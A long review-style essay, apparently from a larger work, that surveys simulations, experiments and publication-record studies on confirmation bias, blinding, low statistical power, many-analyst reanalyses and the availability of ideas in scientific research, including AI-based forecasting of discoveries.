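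The two versions differ less than these outcomes suggest, because the moderate bias also divides a group for a long time before it agrees. Early on, both communities would be split into two camps. On easier problems, where nearly all groups find the better option anyway, the moderate bias adds almost no accuracy but still causes delay. Gabriel and O'Connor defend the tiny difference between their options by arguing that choosing between two options is easy, so only a tiny difference makes it as hard as the problems people struggle with. That is reasonable, but it means the benefit applies to hard questions, not to research in general.

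Social pressure can divide a community in much the same way. Weatherall and O'Connor (2023), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, model researchers who prefer to act as their neighbours do. Lasting camps form when researchers conform to their own clique and so disregard evidence from outside it. An observer could easily mistake this for confirmation bias, although the researchers may be judging the evidence soundly.

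### Two other models of the same bias

If the benefit depended on one particular formula, it would mean little. Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024), in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, replaced Bayes' rule with a simpler rule that psychologists have fitted to human choices. Each agent keeps an estimate Q of an option's value and moves it part of the way towards each new outcome r:

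new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α sets how far an agent's estimate of an option's value moves after each outcome. An unbiased agent uses 0.1 for every outcome. A biased agent uses 0.15 for outcomes that confirm its latest choice and 0.05 for outcomes that count against it. Success counts as +1 and failure as −1. If an agent values its chosen option at 0.2, a success raises the estimate to 0.28 for an unbiased agent and 0.32 for a biased one. A failure lowers it to 0.08 for the unbiased agent and 0.14 for the biased one. Agents also watch one another, and a biased agent treats the failure of an option it rejected as confirmation.

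In groups of up to 20, biased agents usually earned more over 100 rounds than unbiased ones. The exceptions were lone agents when the two options succeeded 60 and 40 per cent of the time, and groups of fewer than four when the options succeeded 90 and 70 per cent of the time. When both options are this good, an agent can be satisfied with the worse one and discount the evidence for the better one. Stronger biases made this problem worse, so groups had to be larger before biased agents did better than unbiased ones. When confirming outcomes had nine times the weight of others, biased groups needed between four and six members to overtake unbiased ones.

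Average earnings reflect both speed and accuracy, since an agent earns more by finding the better option early and by choosing it consistently. The result also depends on a second flaw, which is that the agents choose partly at random. They are more likely to pick the better option when their estimates of the two options are further apart. With the settings used, even agents with perfectly accurate estimates would choose the worse option about one time in six. Confirmation bias makes this mistake rarer by exaggerating the difference between the estimates. Agents that chose more consistently would benefit less from the bias. Removing one bias from a community can therefore reduce its performance if another weakness remains.

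Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Small Crowd*, found a much less useful form of stubbornness. Their agents debate a question with two possible answers. Each starts with a random degree of belief in the right answer, with an average above one half. A randomly chosen speaker gives an argument for the answer they favour. The others revise their beliefs, but overrate arguments for their own side and underrate those against it. The debate ends when everyone is practically certain of one answer or the other. Baccini and colleagues ran the simulation 30,000 times for each combination of group size and bias and recorded how often the majority was right, which measures accuracy rather than speed.

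Before the debate, the majority was right about 84 per cent of the time. After a debate among unbiased agents, it was right 65 per cent of the time in groups of 11 and 52 per cent in groups of 501. In small groups, bias made the majority right more often after the debate, but never more often than before it. Bias helped only because fewer agents changed their minds, so fewer correct majorities were lost, and not through the productive exchange of arguments that Mercier and Sperber described.

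Debate did so badly in the model because agents on the wrong side found strong arguments as often as agents on the right side, so the arguments carried no information about the truth. An experiment that tends to favour the better theory, or a proof that one person can demonstrate to the others, would change this. The result therefore applies best to disputes in which each side can always find another plausible argument. When Baccini and colleagues ran further simulations with different degrees of bias for the agents who were initially right and those who were initially wrong, whether bias helped or harmed the group depended on how strongly each side was biased.

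### Letting theories choose the experiments

In the models so far, researchers compare two options. Real researchers also choose which of countless possible experiments to run, and Wason's students went wrong at this step by testing mainly cases that fitted their guess. Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Zollman modelled this choice in *Against theory-motivated experimentation*. Their simulated world has 20 or 100 variables whose values cluster in patterns. Groups of five or ten agents observe points in this world. Each agent's theory is a small neural network that compresses the agent's observations into three or six internal units and tries to reconstruct them from those units.

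Some agents looked for observations that would confirm their theory, and others looked for ones that would refute it. Some looked where colleagues' theories disagreed, some looked far from anything already observed, and some chose at random. After a fixed amount of work, the model scored each theory's accuracy both on the data the agents had collected, which is all a scientist could check, and on observations drawn from the whole world.

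In 11,372 simulations, agents that experimented at random had the best theories of the world as a whole after 300 observations per group. Agents guided by their theories seemed to do better when judged on their own data, because they had collected observations that their theories could explain. Those observations did not represent the rest of the world well. Trying to refute the theory, the standard remedy for the error Wason's students made, also did worse than random choice, because looking for failures produces a biased sample too.

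However, the design gives random choice a large advantage. The final test covers the whole simulated world evenly, and a random sample prepares researchers well for that. The simulated world also lacks the structure that makes theories useful for choosing experiments. Its clusters are separate patterns, so knowing one reveals little about the next. In chemistry or physics, a law found in one place often holds elsewhere, and researchers use it to rule out experiments that would teach them nothing. Most experiments by someone who mixed chemicals at random would produce nothing interesting.

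Dubova concedes part of this, noting that theories have other functions in science, that perfectly random data collection is impossible, and that the model does not represent every kind of science. She also considers the objection from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which programs often learn faster by choosing their own data. She replies that scientists' strategies do not match the successful ones, which work only in special conditions, such as when the learner already has accurate knowledge of the problem. In a further 9,072 simulations, agents began with theories trained on up to 100 random observations, and random choice still performed best. But a theory trained on 100 random observations is still far from a law that holds everywhere. The model gives good reason to distrust a theory's success on data chosen partly on the basis of that theory, but much weaker reason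 to choose experiments at random.

### Copying what appears to work

Louis and Dubova's *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) extended this model to success-biased learning, which means copying the ideas and methods that appear to work best. Between 20 and 200 agents share data and copy parts of one another's theories over 300 rounds. Under weak success bias, agents copy with little regard to how good a theory looks, while under strong bias, those with poor theories copy from agents whose theories best fit the data collected so far. Agents also favour members of their own community, a cluster linked by earlier copying, to a degree that varies between runs. Louis and Dubova ran 2,301 simulations with randomly chosen settings. They compared each theory's perceived quality, meaning its fit to the data the agents had collected, with its actual quality, measured on fresh data from the simulated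 world.

Agents overrated their theories even when they did not learn from one another, and the gap between perceived and actual quality grew as the world became more complex. One cause was overfitting, in which a flexible theory treats accidents in the data as real patterns. Strong success bias widened the gap. Its effects on quality are given as correlations, which are positive when stronger success bias went with better theories.

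| Quality of the community's theories | Correlation with success bias |
|---|---|
| Perceived, average | +0.17 |
| Actual, average | −0.05 |
| Actual, worst quarter | +0.36 |
| Actual, best quarter | −0.57 |

Copying removed bad theories but also prevented very good ones. Agents working on the same part of the world came to make similar predictions, so the community had less variety to build better theories from. Even in communities that were good at recognising quality, the best theories had a median error of 88, compared with 68 in communities without success bias.

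Whether this counts as a loss depends on the field. The decline at the top matters most in fields where one excellent theory can replace all the others, but the improvement at the bottom could be worth more where the main aim is to avoid serious mistakes. The model measures accuracy after 2,500 experiments, not how quickly a community reaches a given accuracy, so it doesn't directly estimate delay.

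Louis and Dubova also used a computer search to find the social settings that maximised perceived quality, which were strong success bias and the most flexible theories. Communities with these settings ranked at about the 81st percentile for perceived quality but the 32nd for actual quality. Influence within them was about as unequal as citations are in five real fields, including physics and genetics. That match is weak evidence about real science, since citations are unequal for many reasons, such as older papers having had more time to be cited.

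Copying good work may hurt a research community mainly when everyone copies the same work. In a model from *Better than Best*, Wu (2024) found that agents who copied a random solution from among those better than their own could outperform agents who always copied the best one available. The random copiers kept several approaches in use for longer.

The agents in Louis and Dubova's model have no reputations or careers, and they judge a theory by calculating how well it fits the data. Like biased humans, they can favour their own community, and they prefer to experiment where their theories have already worked. But a flexible theory can overfit limited data without any human failing, and copying the theory that fits best is not an error of judgement when nobody can see how well it fits everything else. Researchers without cognitive biases could therefore still overrate their theories and converge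 on the wrong ones, so some of the harm that appears to come from human bias would remain without it.

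## Experiments on scientists' own judgement

In simulations, programmers decide how strongly researchers discount unwelcome results. Experiments on real scientists can test whether they share such biases and how much the biases distort their work. Scientific training alone may not protect against them. Mahoney (1977) described an earlier comparison of scientists and ministers of religion in which both groups showed confirmation bias, but the ministers used disconfirming logic almost twice as often.

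### What researchers expect from small samples

The law of large numbers guarantees that a very large random sample will closely resemble the population it comes from. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) argued that people, including trained scientists, expect the same of small samples and therefore underestimate how much the results of small studies vary by chance.

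The evidence came from questionnaires handed out at two meetings of psychologists, one of them for specialists in mathematical psychology. One question described an experiment on 20 people that had confirmed the researcher's theory with a significant result, z = 2.23. (The z value is the size of an effect divided by the typical size of chance variation.) Respondents had to estimate how likely a further group of 10 people was to give a significant result on its own. The median answer was 85 per cent, and only nine of 84 respondents answered between 40 and 60 per cent.

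The right answer is a little under one half. Suppose the true effect is exactly as large as the first experiment suggested. Because z grows with the square root of the sample size, its expected value for 10 people is

2.23 × √(10/20) = 1.58

The test in the question requires a z of at least 1.645. Chance moves z up or down by about 1, so the second group will reach 1.645 only 47 per cent of the time.

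This probability is the power of a study, its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Tversky and Kahneman show how the mistake leads to studies with low power. A psychologist expects a correlation of 0.35, looks up how many people would make that correlation significant, and tests 33. Even if the guess is correct, the correlation in the sample is about as likely to fall below 0.35 as above it, so the study has a power of about 50 per cent. A power of 80 per cent would take about 62 people. The statistician Jacob Cohen had found an average power of 48 per cent for medium-sized effects in one volume of a psychology journal, which is about what this way of choosing sample sizes would produce. But psychologists may also have run small studies because large ones cost more.

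Two studies of 33 people together contain about as much information as one of 66, so whether small studies waste effort depends on how researchers read the results. In another question, a student finds a surprising effect in 40 animals, repeats the experiment with 20 more, and gets an effect in the same direction, two thirds as large but not significant. The second result supports the first. Yet the most popular advice, which 30 psychologists chose, was to look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups, though chance could easily have produced it. Most respondents also counted a second study as a failed replication when the combined data gave stronger evidence than the first study alone. A field that reasons this way will abandon true findings and spend time explaining chance differences.

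The mathematical psychologists did about as badly as the others, so the error looks like a shared one. Calculation would remove it, and Tversky and Kahneman recommended that researchers compute a study's power before running it. Training may also help. In *Can we shift belief in the ‘Law of Small Numbers’?*, Bishop, Thompson and Parker (2022) gave 100 people with backgrounds in science or social science a task with samples of different sizes. The participants became better at judging whether two samples came from the same population, and 38 per cent said that they had learned to wait for larger samples. But low power persisted for decades after the 1971 warning. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, links low power and flexible analysis to the disappointing results of recent replication projects.

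The survey is weak evidence by modern standards. Tversky and Kahneman did not claim that their respondents were representative, and Peer Community In, a group that reviews research plans, complained in a 2023 assessment that the article gives little detail about its methods.

### Judging a study by its result

Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested whether scientists rate research more highly when they agree with its findings. Advanced graduate students in the sciences did, especially those with strong beliefs. Koehler then tested practising scientists who disagreed about whether telepathy exists. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blogger's account of the study, he wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38 and 30 per cent respectively replied. He sent each of them a report of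 an invented telepathy experiment, with either good or bad methods and either positive or negative results. Both groups gave higher ratings to experiments that supported their own view. The sceptics did so somewhat more, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

It is partly reasonable to judge an experiment's quality by its result. Suppose that half of all telepathy experiments are sound and reach the right answer 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are flawed and are right only 50 per cent of the time. A reader who is 95 per cent sure that telepathy does not exist should then give an experiment that finds telepathy a 22 per cent chance of being sound, and one that finds nothing a 63 per cent chance. Even an unbiased reader would therefore rate the two differently. The mistake is to mark an experiment down because of its result and then cite the low mark as a further reason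 to reject the result, which counts the same belief twice. Readers also have less need to infer an experiment's quality from its result when they have a full description of its methods. Koehler's participants were more even-handed about specific technical points than about general quality.

*How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data* describes a larger test that used scatterplots instead of reports. The 623 biologists surveyed interpreted ambiguous relationships in graphs that differed only in their labels. Many saw a stronger relationship when the labels named variables they expected to be related. The effect was weaker among the most experienced biologists, which suggests that practice in a field can reduce a bias that Koehler found in professionals.

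### Measuring without knowing the answer

Expectations can also affect the data. In an early experiment, students who believed their rats had been bred to solve mazes recorded better performances than students who believed the opposite, although all the rats were ordinary and randomly assigned. Blinding prevents this by hiding from the observer which animals or patients received the treatment. Researchers can therefore estimate the size of the distortion by comparing blinded with unblinded measurements.

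The cleanest comparisons come from clinical trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same patients, so differences between patients cannot explain the gap. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues combined such trials in three analyses. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of treatment by 36 per cent for yes-or-no outcomes such as recovery, 68 per cent for rating scales and 27 per cent for the time until an event, according to *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015).

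These figures apply to outcomes that require judgement. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* also combined four analyses that mixed subjective and objective outcomes, and found that blinding assessors made almost no difference. Those analyses compared different trials, which is a weaker method. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review, reports moderate confidence in the exaggeration based on comparisons within trials and low confidence based on comparisons between trials.

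Holman and colleagues looked for the same effect in evolutionary biology. They found 83 usable pairs of similar experiments, one blinded and one not, and the effect was larger in the unblinded experiment in 53 of them. Adjusted for the number of authors, the unblinded effects were about 27 per cent larger, or 0.29 standard deviations. The uncertainty is wide, from 0.025 to 0.55, and the paired experiments may have differed in other ways. In a much larger automated search of life-science papers, unblinded papers contained a higher proportion of significant results, but their exact p-values were no different from those in blinded papers.

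The typical effect in those experiments was over one standard deviation, so an exaggeration of this size would rarely matter. It matters a great deal when the true effect is zero. If unblinded measurement then added 0.29 standard deviations, an experiment with about 91 animals in each group would produce a significant result half the time. A larger experiment would do so more often, because a larger sample reduces random error but not this bias. Repeating the experiment would help only if someone did it blind.

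Many researchers don't use blinding, though it requires few resources. Holman and colleagues cite surveys in which 6.3 per cent of 960 animal behaviour studies and 24 per cent of 2,220 medical experiments on animals used it. In their own search, they found no sign that blinding had become more common since 2000.

It is less certain how much of the distortion comes from cognitive bias, because an unblinded researcher who wants a publishable result can also drop inconvenient data on purpose. *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) reports an experiment that better separates bias from deliberate distortion. The participants were applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation, who had to complete a programming test. A simple mistake in the code led some applicants, chosen at random, to an expected result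 and others to an unexpected one. Applicants were about 20 per cent more likely to catch the mistake when the result was unexpected. They all wanted the job, so they had good reason to find the mistake in either case.

Mistakes often produce surprising results, so it is sensible to check those results more carefully. But if researchers check only those, the remaining mistakes will tend to agree with what they already believed. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, a paper on research into animal behaviour, cites a similar pattern in psychology, where two thirds of recording errors in several studies favoured the observer's hypothesis, compared with the share of about half expected without bias.

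### Many teams, one dataset

Analysing data involves many choices, such as which cases to exclude and which other factors to allow for. To test how much these choices matter, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, in a study published in 2018, gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency to do so, and nine did not.

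The teams disagreed less than it sounds. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) combined their results and estimated that the odds of a red card were 1.24 times as high for dark-skinned players as for light-skinned players. The spread between analysts was 0.13 on a logarithmic scale, so about two thirds of teams' estimates would fall between 1.09 and 1.41. Teams with similar estimates could still differ on whether the effect was statistically significant.

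*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) points out that the analysts' different ways of framing the problem explained the variation, while their prior beliefs and expertise did not. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, attribute the variation to the question, which the teams interpreted differently. When they reanalysed the data with one precise question, the results varied only within a narrow range. On this account, most of the spread came from teams legitimately answering different questions.

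The red-card question might have been unusually open to interpretation. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) ran a broader test with many colleagues, reported in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. They sampled 100 published studies and had at least five analysts re-examine one claim from each, for a total of 504 reanalyses. Of these, 74 per cent reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite effect. But only 34 per cent of the estimated effect sizes came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no closer to the original results than other analysts.

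If legitimate choices were the only cause of the differences, the new estimates should fall above the original ones about as often as below. They tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 standard deviations compared with 0.43 in the original studies. Confirmation bias among the original researchers, journals' preference for strong results, or analysts' hope of finding fault could explain the gap. The data cannot separate these causes.

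Another project allows a more direct test because its organisers recorded the analysts' opinions beforehand. In 2022 Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke reported how 71 teams had tested whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The teams' 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and the organisers concluded that the analysts' characteristics did not explain the differences.

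Breznau later changed his mind. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, objected to the earlier analysis holding the teams' methods constant, because opinions might influence results through the choice of method. Without that adjustment, teams that favoured immigration reported more positive effects on support for welfare than teams that opposed it. Five choices, including which countries and survey years to use, accounted for about two thirds of the gap.

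The finding is fragile. Only nine teams opposed immigration, and the gap was small until Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines. Auspurg and Brüderl argue in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026) that a coding error in effect excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis, and that the result is no longer significant when those estimates are included. Borjas and Breznau reject the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026).

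Even if Borjas and Breznau are right, political opinion explains little of the variation in the estimates. In their main models, opinion, discipline, skill, experience and team size together account for only 6 or 7 per cent of it, so opinion alone must account for less. Most of the rest seems to come from defensible choices and unclear questions, although some may come from mistakes.

Many-analyst studies measure how much analysts disagree. They are much less informative about errors the analysts share, because a shared error would not change the spread of their results, and nobody knows the true answer to compare those results with.

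### Unexpected results in the laboratory

Each of these experiments looks at a single judgement, whereas working scientists can return to a problem the following week. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar observed this process by sitting in on the weekly meetings of three leading molecular biology laboratories in the United States. Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004) analysed 12 of the meetings, which covered 165 experiments and 417 results, in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*. More than half of the results, 223, contradicted the scientists' predictions.

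At first the scientists blamed the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature, for 196 of the 223 unexpected results and reconsidered the theory for only 27 (12 per cent). In interviews they explained that experiments often go wrong for technical reasons. They followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and 70 did not recur, so their initial suspicion of the method had often been reasonable, even though it looks like confirmation bias. For the 84 results that did recur, they offered theoretical explanations for 51 (61 per cent).

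An observer who had seen only the first reaction would have overestimated the bias several times over. These laboratories mainly lost the time needed for a second experiment, and an unbiased scientist would have spent some of that time anyway. However, nobody followed up 69 of the unexpected results. If some of them were real, the laboratories may have missed discoveries, and no later experiment would have shown what they had missed.

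The meetings also exposed each scientist's reasoning to questions and disagreement from colleagues, the kind of criticism that Popper and Longino rely on, but the counts do not separate the effect of this criticism from that of repeating the experiment. Repetition alone can partly reduce the influence of a theory's plausibility on how people judge evidence. In a companion experiment, 32 people working alone judged whether a pill improved mood, given a plausible or an implausible account of how it worked. At first they were slow to respond to strong evidence for an implausible effect, but they became less so as they saw more cases. By the fortieth case, they responded to the strength of the evidence about equally whatever the theory, although they still rated plausible theories somewhat higher.

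### The gorilla in the data

A scientist can repeat an unexpected result only after noticing it. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tested whether looking for one thing makes people miss another. They gave students invented data on the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took in a day. Plotting steps against body mass index revealed a picture of a waving gorilla. Some students had to test three specific hypotheses and report anything else they could conclude. The others only had to say what they concluded from the data.

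The odds of finding the gorilla were 4.8 times as high for students without a hypothesis (p = 0.034). But only 33 students took part in this comparison, so the law of small numbers applies here as well. Even if the true effect were that strong, a repeat with another 33 students would have only about a 56 per cent chance of reaching significance. The students with hypotheses also had more to do, and they could complete their main tasks without drawing a graph. They may have missed the gorilla because they didn't draw one, rather than because a hypothesis had narrowed their attention.

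In a reply titled *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) objected that a gorilla-shaped pattern in health data is of no more scientific interest than a gorilla-shaped cloud is to a meteorologist. Everyone recognises a gorilla, but a scientific discovery usually requires some idea of what to look for. Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015 because they knew from theory what instruments to build and what signals to expect. On this view, nobody explores data without a hypothesis, since even deciding to plot two variables reflects a guess about what might matter.

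The comparison with the cloud is unfair in one respect, because a gorilla in a health dataset is important to notice. It is excellent evidence that someone made the data up. Felin and colleagues are more convincing on discovery in general, because the experiment measured what a hypothesis made students overlook but not what a good hypothesis would have helped them find. Experts overlook things too. Felin and colleagues cite a study in which 83 per cent of expert radiologists searching lung scans for small nodules missed a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. They add that the radiologists would presumably have found it if asked to look for anything unusual. If so, a second reader with a different task could find much of what the first one missed.

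None of these experiments directly tests the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the law of small numbers to the habit of expecting a sample to resemble its population, and most of the other studies concern the influence of existing beliefs. A direct test would vary how easily an example comes to a working scientist's mind while keeping the evidence the same, and measure whether the scientist's estimates or choice of hypothesis changed. Very few such tests appear to exist. The case that availability misleads scientists therefore depends largely on experiments with other people and on indirect evidence from what scientists choose to study.

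## Experiments and publication records on what scientists choose to study

If availability bias misleads a field, ideas that come to mind easily should attract more research than equally good ideas that come to mind less easily. Testing this requires a measure of the ideas' quality that does not depend on what scientists chose to study. Chemists can get one fairly directly by running the experiments that others passed over.

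### The ingredients chemists prefer

In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) examined which amines chemists use to make amine-templated metal oxides. Chemists grow these crystals in hot water under pressure with the help of an amine, an organic molecule that contains nitrogen. Different amines give crystals with different structures and uses, so a field in search of new materials should try many of them. The published record contains 5,010 structures and 415 amines, but 17 per cent of the amines appear in 79 per cent of the structures. These 70 popular amines appear in an average of 56 structures each, compared with about three for each of the other 345.

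To test whether price or performance might explain why some amines are popular, Jia and colleagues compared 55 amines: 27 popular ones, 16 unpopular ones and 12 that appeared in no published structure. Major suppliers sold all of them, at prices that did not differ significantly between the groups. The chemists ran about ten reactions with each amine, choosing the acidity and the amount of amine at random within physically sensible limits and favouring values near the published recipe. In these 548 reactions, 17 of the 27 popular amines (63 per cent) gave at least one crystal good enough to publish, compared with 21 of the 28 others (75 per cent).

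With so few amines, the data cannot rule out that popular ones succeed up to about 12 percentage points more often than the others. But an advantage of that size could not explain why each popular amine appears in 18 times as many structures.

Chemists also chose reaction conditions out of habit. Jia and colleagues looked up 557 reactions, including failures, that three students had run in their laboratory over three years. The students worked almost entirely at pH 8, the value in an earlier published recipe, although the random reactions succeeded over a wide range of pH and somewhat more often at higher values.

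These habits made the data less informative. Jia and colleagues trained some machine-learning models on 467 reactions that people had chosen, and others on 370 random reactions with the same 37 amines. They then tested the best model of each kind on 110 new reactions, using 11 amines that appeared in neither training set. The model trained on random reactions predicted 79 per cent of the outcomes correctly, compared with 69 per cent for the model trained on human choices. Predicting failure every time would have been 63 per cent accurate, since 69 of the 110 reactions failed. The two models gave different predictions for 23 reactions. The model trained on human choices predicted that all 23 would fail, but 16 succeeded.

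The test reactions were random, which favours the model trained on random reactions. Random choice had a similar advantage in the simulations of *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*. A further round of experiments gave more mixed results. For two amines, each model predicted successes that the other did not. The model trained on human choices was right in 16 of 20 cases, and the model trained on random reactions in 12 of 20. The chemists' habits therefore reflected real knowledge of where success was likely. But for six other amines, only the model trained on random reactions predicted any additional successes, and all six produced at least one.

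Jia and colleagues decline to name the psychological cause. Chemists may favour symmetrical molecules because they find them attractive or because they remember them more easily, and either habit would produce the same record. Only the second would be an example of the availability heuristic. In *Confessions of an Irrational Chemist*, an informal account, the same group describes the pattern as following the crowd, but acknowledges that this can be a useful rule when the payoff is uncertain and the risks are high.

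The experiment rules out price, supply and difficulty as reasons for neglecting some amines, but not incentives or missing information. Before the experiment, nobody knew that the neglected amines worked as well as the popular ones. Even an unbiased student who needs a crystal for a thesis has good reason to start from a published recipe. Still, testing the neglected amines would have taken only a few reactions each, with ingredients at ordinary prices, and would have yielded new compounds. That makes it harder to believe that everyone had weighed the options correctly.

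The field is narrow, and researchers in at least one other area seem to have made the opposite error. Polyethylene glycol, an additive that helps proteins to crystallise, appears in 36 per cent of entries in the main database of protein structures, although its true success rate is 59 per cent. Many proteins crystallise with it as the only additive. Jia and colleagues suggest that researchers here tried too many new things.

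### What comes to mind in a whole community

Explaining the choices of whole fields by availability requires a measure of how easily an idea comes to a community. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, proposed one. They argue that the more scientists work on a combination of topics, the more often their colleagues read and hear about it, and the more easily it comes to mind. Their program imitates this process by taking random walks through the literature:

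1. Start with a property, such as thermoelectricity, the ability to turn heat into electricity.
2. Pick a random paper that mentions it.
3. Pick a random author or material from that paper.
4. Pick another random paper by that author or about that material, and repeat.

A step through a material represents reading, and a step through an author represents what a scientist remembers from earlier work or hears from a collaborator. The program then removes the authors' names, treats each walk as a sentence, and learns which materials tend to occur near the property. Its predictions are the 50 nearest materials that no paper has yet linked to the property. This measures cognitive availability, because a material ranks highly if active researchers can easily get to it from the property.

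Sourati and Evans compared the program with an earlier one that learned only from the words of abstracts. For three energy-related properties, they used papers published before 2001 to predict discoveries up to 2018, and their program's predictions came true about twice as often. It was also 43 per cent more accurate at matching about 4,000 existing drugs to 100 diseases. Between 36 and 38 per cent of the drugs it selected for COVID-19 entered a clinical trial within a year, compared with 10 per cent for the word-based program. The program also ranked scientists by how likely they were to make a discovery. Of the 50 it ranked highest for thermoelectric materials, 40 per cent published such a discovery a year later.

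A "discovery" here is the first paper to connect a material with a property, or, for COVID-19, the start of a trial, whatever the trial found. The program therefore predicts where scientists will look. They may look there because they consider only what is familiar, or because familiarity is a good guide. For example, the program correctly predicted that researchers would test the hormone progesterone against COVID-19. Many walks had linked coronaviruses to progesterone through papers on immunity and on differences between the sexes. The researchers who started the trials gave similar reasons: fewer women than men were dying, and progesterone reduces inflammation. This is sound reasoning from relevant knowledge, and an unbiased scientist might have reasoned the same way.

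It is also unclear how much of the program's success comes from tracking people. Wu, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs*, repeated two of the tests and compared walks that could pass through authors with walks that avoided them where possible. They also varied the number of walks, and the figures below are for the number that worked best for each method, which a forecaster could not have known in advance.

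| Share of the top 50 predictions that came true | Thermoelectric materials | COVID-19 drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Walks that could pass through authors | 79–83% | 48–52% |
| Walks that avoided authors | 64% | 44% |
| Picking at random | 7% | 9% |

Including information about authors clearly helped with thermoelectric materials, but helped less with drugs. Wu and colleagues conclude that much of the signal may come from the relations among materials, drugs and concepts rather than from where experts direct their attention. They also point out that the test counts a thermoelectric "discovery" whenever a material and the keyword appear in the same abstract, even if no one has confirmed the property.

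### Promising ideas far from any expert

Being able to predict what scientists will study does not show that they are studying the wrong things. Testing that requires examining ideas they are unlikely to have. In *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery*, Sourati and Evans (2022) scored hypotheses linking a material to a property by their plausibility and their distance from existing experts. They judged plausibility from how the literature uses the words for the material and the property, and measured distance as the shortest chain of papers, authors and concepts between the material and the property. A setting called β controlled how much each score counted. At −1 the program chose only the ideas closest to experts, at 0 it considered only plausibility, and at 1 it chose only the most distant ideas.

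If scientists always pursued the best ideas first, the program's choices should become less promising as β rises above 0 and the program moves away from the experts. Sourati and Evans estimated promise separately, using physical theory for the materials and known networks of interacting proteins for the drugs. As β rose from negative to positive values, scientists went on to publish a sharply smaller share of the hypotheses. The average promise held up until β reached about 0.4, and in the cases they examined it rose above the average for published discoveries before falling. They found the best balance at β values of 0.2 to 0.3, where the hypotheses were promising but scientists were very unlikely to propose them.

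This is the most direct evidence that scientific communities leave good ideas untried because few people are in a position to think of them. But the ideas' promise was nearly all estimated by calculation, and nobody made the materials or gave anyone the drugs as part of the study. Sourati and Evans had calculated scores for only about 45 per cent of the properties. The score for thermoelectric materials covers one component of performance, and a drug that acts near the right proteins may still do nothing for patients.

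Hypotheses far from experts may also be harder to test. A team that tests an idea between two fields needs the skills and equipment of both, and if no team has them, the idea can remain untested after many people have thought of it. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* describes a similar pattern in links among compounds, genes and diseases. Scientists combined facts sooner when the facts were close together in the citation network, but they combined only a small percentage of those available. The paper lists possible reasons, including lack of resources, lack of interest and combinations that gave negative results.

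In the 1980s the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some studies linked Raynaud's disorder, a circulation problem, to thick blood, while others showed that fish oil thins blood. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, and later experiments supported the idea. Specialists in the two fields were unlikely to think of it because they didn't read each other's papers.

These specialists could all have missed the idea without making an error of judgement. The availability heuristic distorts how people weigh what they know, so it cannot explain why someone who has never read about fish oil missed the idea. A hypothesis can therefore have low cognitive availability even in a community without cognitive biases. With the same training, reading and contacts, such a community would overlook many of the same ideas. Removing the heuristic would recover only the ideas that researchers knew enough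 to consider but passed over for more familiar ones. Sourati and Evans's method cannot measure what share of the overlooked ideas these are.

### Cautious searches and neglected genes

*Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) compares the order in which scientists explored biomedicine with a more efficient order, using millions of articles published over 30 years. It represents knowledge as a network of molecules, linking any two that appeared in the same article. Researchers mostly explored the parts of the network around molecules that were already important.

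UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) describes how Rzhetsky and colleagues used a supercomputer to test thousands of other research strategies. Real fields became more conservative as they aged, concentrating more on well-studied molecules. The efficient strategies instead started near known molecules and took larger risks later, once most of the easy links had been found. Publishing failed experiments also sped up discovery. The researchers conclude that existing habits slow science, especially in mature fields, but probably serve scientists' careers.

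A companion study found that researchers were six times as likely to repeat a known link as to report a new one. This ratio stayed stable for 25 years, even though the number of possible new links grew enormously. Papers with new links received more citations on average, but their citation counts varied more. The team argues that the higher average doesn't make up for the risk, particularly for young researchers who must publish often.

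This comparison probably exaggerates the waste, for two reasons. Testing a link again sometimes checks or refines the earlier result, which is useful when many first results are wrong. Counting experiments also does not account for how much harder an unfamiliar molecule is to work with.

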